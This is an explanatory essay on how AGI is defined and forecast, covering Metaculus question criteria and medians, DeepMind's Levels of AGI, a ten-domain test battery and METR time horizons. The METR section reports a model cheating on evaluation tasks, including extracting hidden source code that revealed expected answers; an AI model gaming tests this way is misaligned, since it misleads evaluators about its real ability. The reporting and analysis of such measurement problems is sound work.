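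OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since finished *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game, in about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. That run would not have met the Atari conditions either, because the software gave Astra the player's position as well as screenshots and paused the game while the model computed its next move. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who set up the run, said nobody should treat it as a benchmark. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the Atari test remains open partly because nobody has run it properly on a recent model.

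Some of the weak criteria are now hard to check as written. The Loebner contest no longer runs, although a similar test would count. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is harder to check, because developers train models on vast amounts of web text and rarely publish a full list of it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model meets the limit.

Among the strong tests, models have most clearly reached the MMLU bar. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model averaged about 92%. But a separate Metaculus question about MMLU, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open in November 2025, with a median forecast of January 2026. Its terms may be stricter, or the administrators may have lacked a result in the right form.

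The other three strong tests appear to be unresolved. Developers seldom report APPS scores now that newer coding tests exist, so a model may be able to reach 90% without anyone having published the result. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated a general system that builds the model car and also handles the other tests, or one that passes a two-hour Turing test under the required conditions. Metaculus now links to an archived copy of the car publisher's assembly guides, but any equivalent kit would do.

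### How one test can delay the date

A system must pass every part, so the date depends on which part is passed last. A better model tends to improve on several tests at once, but that doesn't help with a test that nobody runs, and a company probably gains little from training its flagship model to play an old Atari game under these conditions.

Two forecasts from the end of August 2025 suggest how much the bundling matters. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) set a limit of 30 minutes, far tighter than the weak bundle's 100 hours, and had a median forecast of February 2026. The median for the whole bundle was April 2027. The comparison is rough, because only 61 people had answered the game question, against 1,674 for the bundle, but it suggests that forecasters expected some AI to learn the game fairly soon and were less sure that the same system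 would pass everything else. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet against it because of both the game and the rule requiring a unified system.

### Why the weak date moved later and then earlier

In the early 2020s the weak date came forward quickly. The Decoder reported that the forecast was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026. By the time the Manifold market on weak AGI opened, it was October 2025. Later medians on Metaculus were as follows:

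| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | April 19, 2027 | – |
| October 30, 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 26, 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the weak median moved 16 months later, although models kept improving. The passage of time could account for the whole shift. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a quarter of their probability before January 9, 2026, and another quarter after June 5, 2030. If they kept their views and only ruled out the dates that had passed when January came without a qualifying system, the new median would be the old 62.5% point, because half of the remaining 75% lies on each side of it. If the probability between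 the old median in April 2027 and June 2030 was evenly spread, that point falls in November 2028.

The actual median in July 2026 was three months earlier than that, even though more dates had passed by then, which should have pushed it later still. Forecasters may therefore have become more optimistic about AI while their median moved later. Whether individual forecasters revised their dates this way is conjecture.

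Other explanations are conjecture too. Forecasters may have decided that Metaculus would apply the Atari condition exactly as written. They may also have lost confidence in rapid progress generally, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters seem to have done when they pushed their dates back by about four years in December 2025. Isshiki's (一色) *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* describes that change. But the strong question's median moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026, which is evidence against a general loss of confidence. A cause specific to the weak question seems more likely, such as the game or that more of its probability lay on dates that were about to pass.

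By late October 2026, the weak median had moved almost a year earlier and the strong median about two years earlier. Astra came out in the meantime, and its results are a plausible cause, though the medians alone can't confirm this. That month, Todd (2026) argued in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters, including himself, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months.

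Metaculus also showed a quarter of the weak question's probability falling before September 23, 2026, a month before the reading, even though the question was still open. Some forecasters may believe that a system has already qualified and that the administrators will backdate the result. Others may not have updated their forecasts, in which case the median lags behind current opinion.

### Whether the tests measure AGI

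One objection is that these bars measure a set of tests that happened to be available in 2020. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI* points out that narrow systems have repeatedly mastered tasks that people once thought would need general intelligence. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* raises the concern that a rigid model could meet the strong criteria without being able to develop truly new capabilities. In April 2026, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would judge the Metaculus question too weak once it resolved, but only seven people had traded.

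Andy Matuschak, by contrast, considers GPT-4 a weak, slow and forgetful AGI already, and thinks the Metaculus criteria describe something closer to a weak superintelligence. The bars also don't account for harm, so a model can get one in ten medical questions wrong on MMLU and still reach the required average.

The unified-system rule answers part of the objection, because a developer can't collect four specialist programs and call them one AI. The rule is harder to apply when a language model uses a separate program to play the game and then describes its progress. That arrangement might satisfy the requirement that the system explain itself, even though the model hasn't learned to play.

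A stronger defence of using a set of public tests is that Metaculus can at least resolve the question, because anyone can check whether a robot built the car. Forecasters can also see which tests remain open and argue about those.

This defence depends on the criteria staying fixed, but they have changed. Anyone who forecast the strong question while the 75% floor was in place and hasn't updated since now has a forecast on an easier question. Barnett later called his wording out of date and wrote a new question with a single component, a Turing test of at least two hours. The judges and human participants are experts on how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

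With five human participants, the AI would pass if half the judges picked one of the humans as the most likely impostor. Judges who couldn't tell the six participants apart would pick a human five times out of six (83%). The AI could therefore pass even if judges identified it three times as often as they would by guessing.

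## Bars set by comparison with people

Most of Metaculus's tests require a fixed score, such as 90%, while other proposals compare a system with people. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" ranks a system among adults who have the skill in question. A test battery from a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, awards points for abilities that a well-educated adult would have.

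### The grid in "Levels of AGI"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI in *Levels of AGI* (2023) and concluded that a series of levels would be more useful than a single threshold. They rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is either narrow or general. The table lists the levels with some of their examples, which they call approximate.

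| Level | Bar | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
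| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the bar on most cognitive tasks, though it can do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so they called them "Emerging AGI".

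Several rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels in the grid. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of task, which corresponds to the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level and think Competent best fits many of the others. People who agree on what a system can do may therefore disagree on whether it is AGI, because their thresholds can be three levels apart.

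Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to cover areas such as language, mathematics, spatial reasoning and social skills, and to test whether a system can learn new skills and asks for help when appropriate. They do not specify the tasks or say whether any particular one of these abilities is required. They also do not set the share of tasks a system must pass. They predict "a very high percentage", but probably less than 100%, because people count as generally intelligent even though they are better at some tasks than others. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 184 of 200 tasks (92%) would be a Competent AGI if the required share were 90%, but not if it were 95%.

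Without that share, testers would struggle even to show that a system falls short. Morris and colleagues say that testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But if a system may fail a few tasks, testers also have to know how many failures are too many. Morris and colleagues also want testers to keep adding tasks, so a system could lose its rating without changing.

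Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticize the choice between "narrow" and "general", as Lassiter and Bent report. They instead propose five levels of generality, the highest of which requires a system to perform every human cognitive task in every domain. A system that did all office work well but could not follow a film would rank somewhere in the middle.

### Why a high percentile can mean frequent errors

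A percentile measures the share of people a system beats, which can be very different from how often it is right. Suppose a group of doctors all diagnose the same 100 difficult cases, and 90% of the doctors get fewer than 40 right. A system that gets 40 right reaches the Expert level, although it misdiagnoses 60 patients. Now suppose a group of pharmacists each copy 1,000 doses from prescriptions onto labels, and more than half of them make no mistakes. A system that makes ten mistakes is 99% accurate, but it ranks below the median pharmacist and doesn't reach the Competent level.

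OpenAI's o3 model similarly beat the experts' score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while still getting about one in eight wrong. It scored 87.7% in December 2024, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

Morris and colleagues use the image generator DALL-E 2 as their example of an Expert system. They rated it Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but not Exceptional because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. This seems to compare it with people in general, but their rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. DALL-E 2 might have ranked much lower against working illustrators.

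A percentile, like an accuracy score, doesn't show which tasks the AI gets wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A human consultant with the same average as the AI would probably be easier to work with, because colleagues have a fair idea of what people find difficult.

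Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to be less likely to carry out tasks incorrectly, which is plausible if the comparison is with lower levels. But how many errors remain depends on how well people do the task, so an Expert rating guarantees 99.9% accuracy only on tasks where the 90th-percentile person already achieves it.

Percentiles work badly on very easy tasks. If 70 people out of 100 get full marks on a reading test, a system with full marks outperforms only the other 30, and no system could count as Superhuman. Percentiles work better on hard tasks, because a fixed bar of 90% is pointless on an exam where the best person in the world gets 60%. They also suit hypothetical tasks, because graders who can't say whether an essay about a Europe without the printing press is correct may still be able to rank it among essays by historians.

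### A separate scale for autonomy

In the two-bar definition, the required success rate depends on how much harm an error does. Morris and colleagues keep the same performance bar regardless of harm and address risk with a second scale, which describes how much of a task people hand over to AI. At level 0, a person does everything. AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant that a person calls on at level 2, an equal collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads while a person gives guidance at level 4, and an agent that acts alone at level 5. The risks they list range from over-reliance at level 1 to misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its users do not want, at level 5.

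Better performance makes more autonomy workable, but people can still choose less. Morris and colleagues think full autonomy would probably work only with an Exceptional AGI or better, and they assume such a system would consult a person when necessary. They expect general systems to become useful as consultants at a lower performance level than narrow ones. A general system's performance is likely to vary across tasks, so one that is only Emerging overall may reach the Competent or even Expert level on some of them.

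Keeping risk separate means that a system's rating doesn't depend on how people use its answers. This avoids the problem of the dose question that is hypothetical in a classroom and critical on a ward. But the rating is little help to a hospital deciding whether someone should check the system's doses. A system that sets doses as accurately as the median pharmacist is Competent at that task, but the hospital still has to find out how often it is wrong.

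### Ten domains and a hundred points

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors, is based on tests that psychologists use on people. It takes its structure from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who score well on recalling word lists also tend to score well on recalling stories, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory to some degree.

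The battery adapts the classification into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that earns all 100 is AGI. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
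| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
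| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the models. GPT-5 gained nothing in speed or in either kind of long-term memory.

Within a domain, each ability is worth a few points, which a system usually earns by clearing a bar. Many bars are fixed scores. For example, a system earns both algebra points if it solves more than 90% of the algebra problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, as long as it hasn't memorized them and can handle small changes to them. Other bars come from human results. One test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, requires a score of 87.5%, which *A Definition of AGI* gives as the human level.

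At least one bar is a percentile of human scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. A system that scores below the human median earns no points, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles earns 1, and one at or above the 90th earns 2. Testers apply this scale once to puzzles shown as pictures and once to the same kind of puzzle described in words.

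GPT-5's total of 57% is the share of points it earned by clearing bars, not the share of questions it got right. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which is about reading clocks. A system that scores 79% on all five earns no points, the same as one that guesses. Scoring is lenient in other places, such as science, where top grades on the school-leaving exams in chemistry and biology earn full points even if the system knows no physics.

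The weights are also a choice. *A Definition of AGI* weights its ten domains equally because nobody knows how much each ability matters in an AI system, but accepts that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage and splitting the rest equally among the other nine domains would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to about 51%.

Anyone can grade a system by hand from the descriptions and examples, although two graders may reach different totals. Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The best current systems would probably score higher than 57%, but it isn't known by how much, or whether any would earn points for long-term memory.

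### A total of 90% with no memory

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage scores 90%, the same as a system that earns 9 points out of 10 in every domain. But the first system forgets each conversation when it ends, so it could not recall a colleague's name two days after hearing it or apply a correction from last week. *A Definition of AGI* uses the same 90% example and describes the condition as a form of "amnesia" that would severely limit the system.

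This problem disappears at 100%, because a system can earn every point only by clearing every bar. The averaging rule and the pass-every-part rule then give the same result. The problem occurs when people read a lower total as a measure of how close a system is to AGI, or when they set the threshold for the total at 95%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the domain scores. He uses the generalized mean

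$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the $s_i$ are the scores in the n domains and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and at the extreme only the lowest one matters. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from 1 down to −1 and averages the results. GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (The 58% is one point above the total that *A Definition of AGI* now reports.)

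Fourati's method rewards improvements to the weakest domain. He simulates a future model that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. This change raises the ordinary average from 58% to 61% and the geometric mean (p = 0) from 16% to about 55%.

But the 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% would have given GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 39%. No test can distinguish an ability of one millionth from one of 1%, so the low figure shows that GPT-5 has a serious gap but doesn't measure its size. Fourati also notes that his totals are close to the two models' scores on two hard reasoning benchmarks, but with only two models, that could easily be a coincidence.

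How strict the rule should be depends partly on whether a system can work around its weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) observes that competent adults do this all the time, as when a student who procrastinates works twice as hard after a bad grade. It attributes this to metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own performance. A person with a poor memory can keep a diary, and developers give models long context windows so they can reread earlier material. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. If so, it makes sense to treat a zero in memory as disqualifying. There is much less reason to disqualify a system for a weakness that has an efficient and dependable workaround.

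### Four points for not making things up

The battery treats hallucination, in which a model states invented facts with confidence, as a failure of memory retrieval. To earn the 4 points for avoiding it, a system must answer SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without using the internet and hallucinate on fewer than 5% of them. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of these points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions and that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often.

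Cutting GPT-5's rate from 30% to 6% would have made it far more dependable but added no points to its total, while a further cut to just under 5% would add all four. A system that clears this bar can still make almost 50 errors in a thousand questions, whereas the 99.9% bar for critical tasks allows one.

As with accuracy, a system may be able to clear this bar by declining to answer. If testers count errors as a share of all questions, as Khoja and Hiscott seem to do in their figures, a system could decline 900 questions out of 1,000, answer 60 correctly and get 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 4%, even though 40% of the answers it gave were false.

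The ban on internet searches makes the result less useful for judging reliability in practice. A system that looks up every drug dose in an official database may be safer than one that relies on memory, even if it hallucinates badly when testers cut off its access. *A Definition of AGI* counts such searches as another contortion because they hide the model's inability to recall what it has learned. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure memory, but a pharmacist doesn't seem less intelligent for checking a reference book.

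The battery addresses reliability elsewhere. One of the points for reading long documents requires a hallucination rate below 1%, and evaluators should rephrase questions to check whether the score drops. But these requirements are worth only a few points, and the battery has no general bar for how consistently a system must succeed when it repeats a task.

### A forecast built from the missing points

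In October 2025, Adam Khoja, one of the battery's co-authors, used it to predict when AGI will arrive. In the article with Hiscott, he gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Khoja and Hiscott sort the gaps in GPT-5's performance by the kind of progress needed to close them. They judge that almost all need only ordinary research and engineering, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024. They put nothing in their third category, which is for gaps that would need a change as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

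Khoja and Hiscott can point to recent gains in vision and spatial memory. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's best score rose from 43.8% with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8% with GPT-5 in August 2025. The battery requires more than 80%, which models would have reached in another five or six months at that pace. On MindCube, where a model has to keep track of a space from a few views of it, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7% between the same two models. At that pace, models would reach the required 90% in the middle of 2027. Both estimates are very rough because each extends a straight line through only two scores. On IntPhys 2, a test of whether events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, and there was no trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to help there too.

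Memory is different, because current models stop learning when their training ends. GPT-5 was missing 43 points, of which 10 were for memory storage. If ordinary engineering recovered all of the other 33, the total would still be only 90%. To get above 95%, a model needs at least 6 of the 10 memory points. Khoja gives even odds for 2028, which implies that he thinks a breakthrough in memory by then is at least as likely as not. If he gave the other gaps an independent 80% chance of closing in time, he would have to give memory a chance of about 63%.

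The article doesn't show how Khoja turned the list of gaps into probabilities, so the dates are one informed person's judgement. The battery makes that judgement easier to criticize, because someone who thinks continual learning needs a much bigger change than Khoja thinks can reject his date without arguing about what AGI means.

Because the forecast uses a threshold of 95% instead of 100%, a model could pass with 96% without earning any of the four hallucination points, or without being able to recognize speech, which is also worth four points. The forecast therefore covers some systems that would not qualify as AGI under the battery.

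### Which people to compare with

Many of these bars exclude most people. A perfect score on the battery requires reaching the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles, so that test alone would keep about nine in ten people in the comparison population from a perfect score. *A Definition of AGI* says that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, rather than someone with a college degree.

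The Competent level in "Levels of AGI" requires a system to reach the 50th percentile among people who do the task in question. It has to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and the median radiologist at reading scans, and so on for most cognitive tasks. This is more demanding than "50th percentile" sounds, because no human comes close to meeting it.

Google DeepMind researchers, including Morris, have since chosen a broader comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. It reports the share of the sample that a system outperforms on each faculty, without combining the results into a total. So far the researchers have published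 profiles only for imaginary systems, because several faculties still lack good tests.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching the abilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which raises the share. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be one in eleven.

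People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes most of them is odd. Such a definition can also mislead the public. Someone who hears that AI has not reached "human level" may imagine a machine less capable than an ordinary adult, when it has missed a standard that almost no adult meets.

The case for a demanding bar rests on what people expect AGI to do. A hospital can't replace a radiologist with a system that only reads scans better than the median adult, who can't read them at all. Much of the hope and fear about AGI concerns work that few people can do, such as designing drugs or writing advanced software. A system meant to replace a whole staff of specialists has to match each of them at their own job, even though no single employee could do that. In its survey of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute uses a still higher standard, the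 90th-percentile professional.

This is a good argument about replacing specialists, but it doesn't settle what "general intelligence" should mean. *A Definition of AGI* uses "AGI" for AI that matches a well-educated adult, and "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Either could arrive first. With separate terms, a forecaster who says 2028 and one who says 2045 may find that they are predicting different events.

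One compromise would be to give a system and ordinary adults the same training, such as a month of practice at each task, and then compare them. The bar would then test the ability to learn, and people wouldn't score poorly just because they had never studied accounting. It would still leave out jobs such as surgery, which take years to learn.

Testers also have to decide what help the people in the comparison group get. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists diagnosing published medical cases among the areas where AI has overtaken experts. The doctors in that comparison were generalists who couldn't search for information, and the result came from a preprint by the system's developer. Specialists with their usual reference works might have done much better. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tools. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing an AI system with its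 real alternative, for example a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids.

Comparing AI with people may also make its abilities look more uneven than they are, just as people would look very uneven if measured against a pocket calculator. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether the unevenness is a basic property of AI or a result of measuring it against humans.

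Comparison with people is still useful to someone deciding whether to let a system work alone, because the alternative is usually a person. But the specialists in the comparison group also make mistakes, and a system that only matches them may err just as often.

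## METR's time horizons and the effect of the chosen success rate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled professionals take to complete it, whereas the percentile levels and the ten-domain battery compare a system's performance with people's. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR uses time horizons to track ability and does not say that any particular horizon would make a system AGI. But forecasters base AGI definitions and dates on time horizons, and those dates depend heavily on which success rate they choose.

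### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script (a small program made of typed commands), takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Software scores every task.

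To find a task's length, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do it as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no successful attempt for a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each model then tries each task, typically six to eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

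The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest. If t is the length of a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. A post by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

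$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

On the original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The curve through those two values has a slope of about 0.58 and predicts success rates of 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which was close to the model's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results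 on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first third could depend on the model for those, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

The human times depend on who does the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

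Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

### Richard Ngo's "t-AGI"

Kwa and colleagues trace the idea of a human time horizon to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who used it to define AGI. In 2023 he proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that does most kinds of mental work better than most experts can in time t. A one-second AGI would have to recognize objects and judge whether sentences are grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to do most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI would have to found a startup or write an operating system. Ngo expected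 a one-year AGI to beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always break longer projects into parts. He judged the systems of the time to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's tasks are mostly about software. Ngo also compares a system's work with that of experts, so the standard depends on how well the experts do in the time allowed, whereas METR fixes a success rate in advance. If nine in ten experts can complete a certain kind of one-hour task, a model that completes half of those tasks has a one-hour horizon, but it would probably not count as a one-hour AGI under Ngo's definition because it is far less reliable than the experts.

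Kwa and colleagues nevertheless borrowed Ngo's one-month level for their main forecast. They counted a month as 167 working hours, and noted that a new employee often needs about that long to become useful. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon. They warned that a one-month horizon on software tasks is different from a one-month AGI, though they thought a system with that horizon might be generally capable too.

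Other forecasters connect the trend to AGI directly. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and takes that pace to suggest a median of three years until AGI, though its author expects growth to slow. The AI Futures Project also uses the trend in its forecasts. A forecaster who equates AGI with a one-month horizon at 50% success is counting a system that fails at half of its month-long projects as AGI, which is easy to overlook when the forecast is given as a single date.

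### Horizons measured in 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. After enlarging the suite to 228 tasks in January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Estimates for the same models also rose, from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5.

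The table shows both horizons for three of Anthropic's models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (enlarged suite) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (enlarged suite) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

None of these values is precise. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval on the original suite runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the enlarged suite, which has few tasks that long. METR has timed people on only five of that suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and has estimated the times for the rest.

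There are so few long tasks that a handful can move a result by hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a criticism of the original suite, points out that the best models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. METR later found that leaving out the tasks available online, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimization problems, which make up most of the public tasks on which it improved.

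OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June 2026, because it cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In its evaluation of the model, METR (2026) gives three 50% horizons:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
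|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference between the first and last rows equals at least 18 months of progress, and it comes entirely from the choice of how to score cheating. METR usually counts cheating as failure. That seems right for a measure of useful work, since a customer who orders a faster program gains nothing from one that only appears faster on the test.

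*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The Information reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (relayed by Faisal, 2026, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

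METR also added more open-ended work, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks resemble the hypothetical tier of the two-bar definition, so a week-long horizon on software is weak evidence that a model would reach even the lower 80% bar.

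### From a success rate to a delay

Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon, so models reach any given task length later at 99% than at 50%. The delay depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple assumption, that an AI agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the task takes a human.

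Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and Ord describes an agent by its half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, since it has to get through both days. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. One possible explanation is that long tasks have many steps, a mistake in any step can ruin the whole task, and agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

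With a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

and the horizon at success rate p is therefore

$$t_p = h\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

For 99%, log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of about 6.1 doublings. The 99.9% horizon is about 1/693 of the 50% horizon, a gap of about 9.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 24 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99.9% horizon reaches it about 38 months after. Ord did the same calculation with the older seven-month doubling time and got delays of about four and six years.

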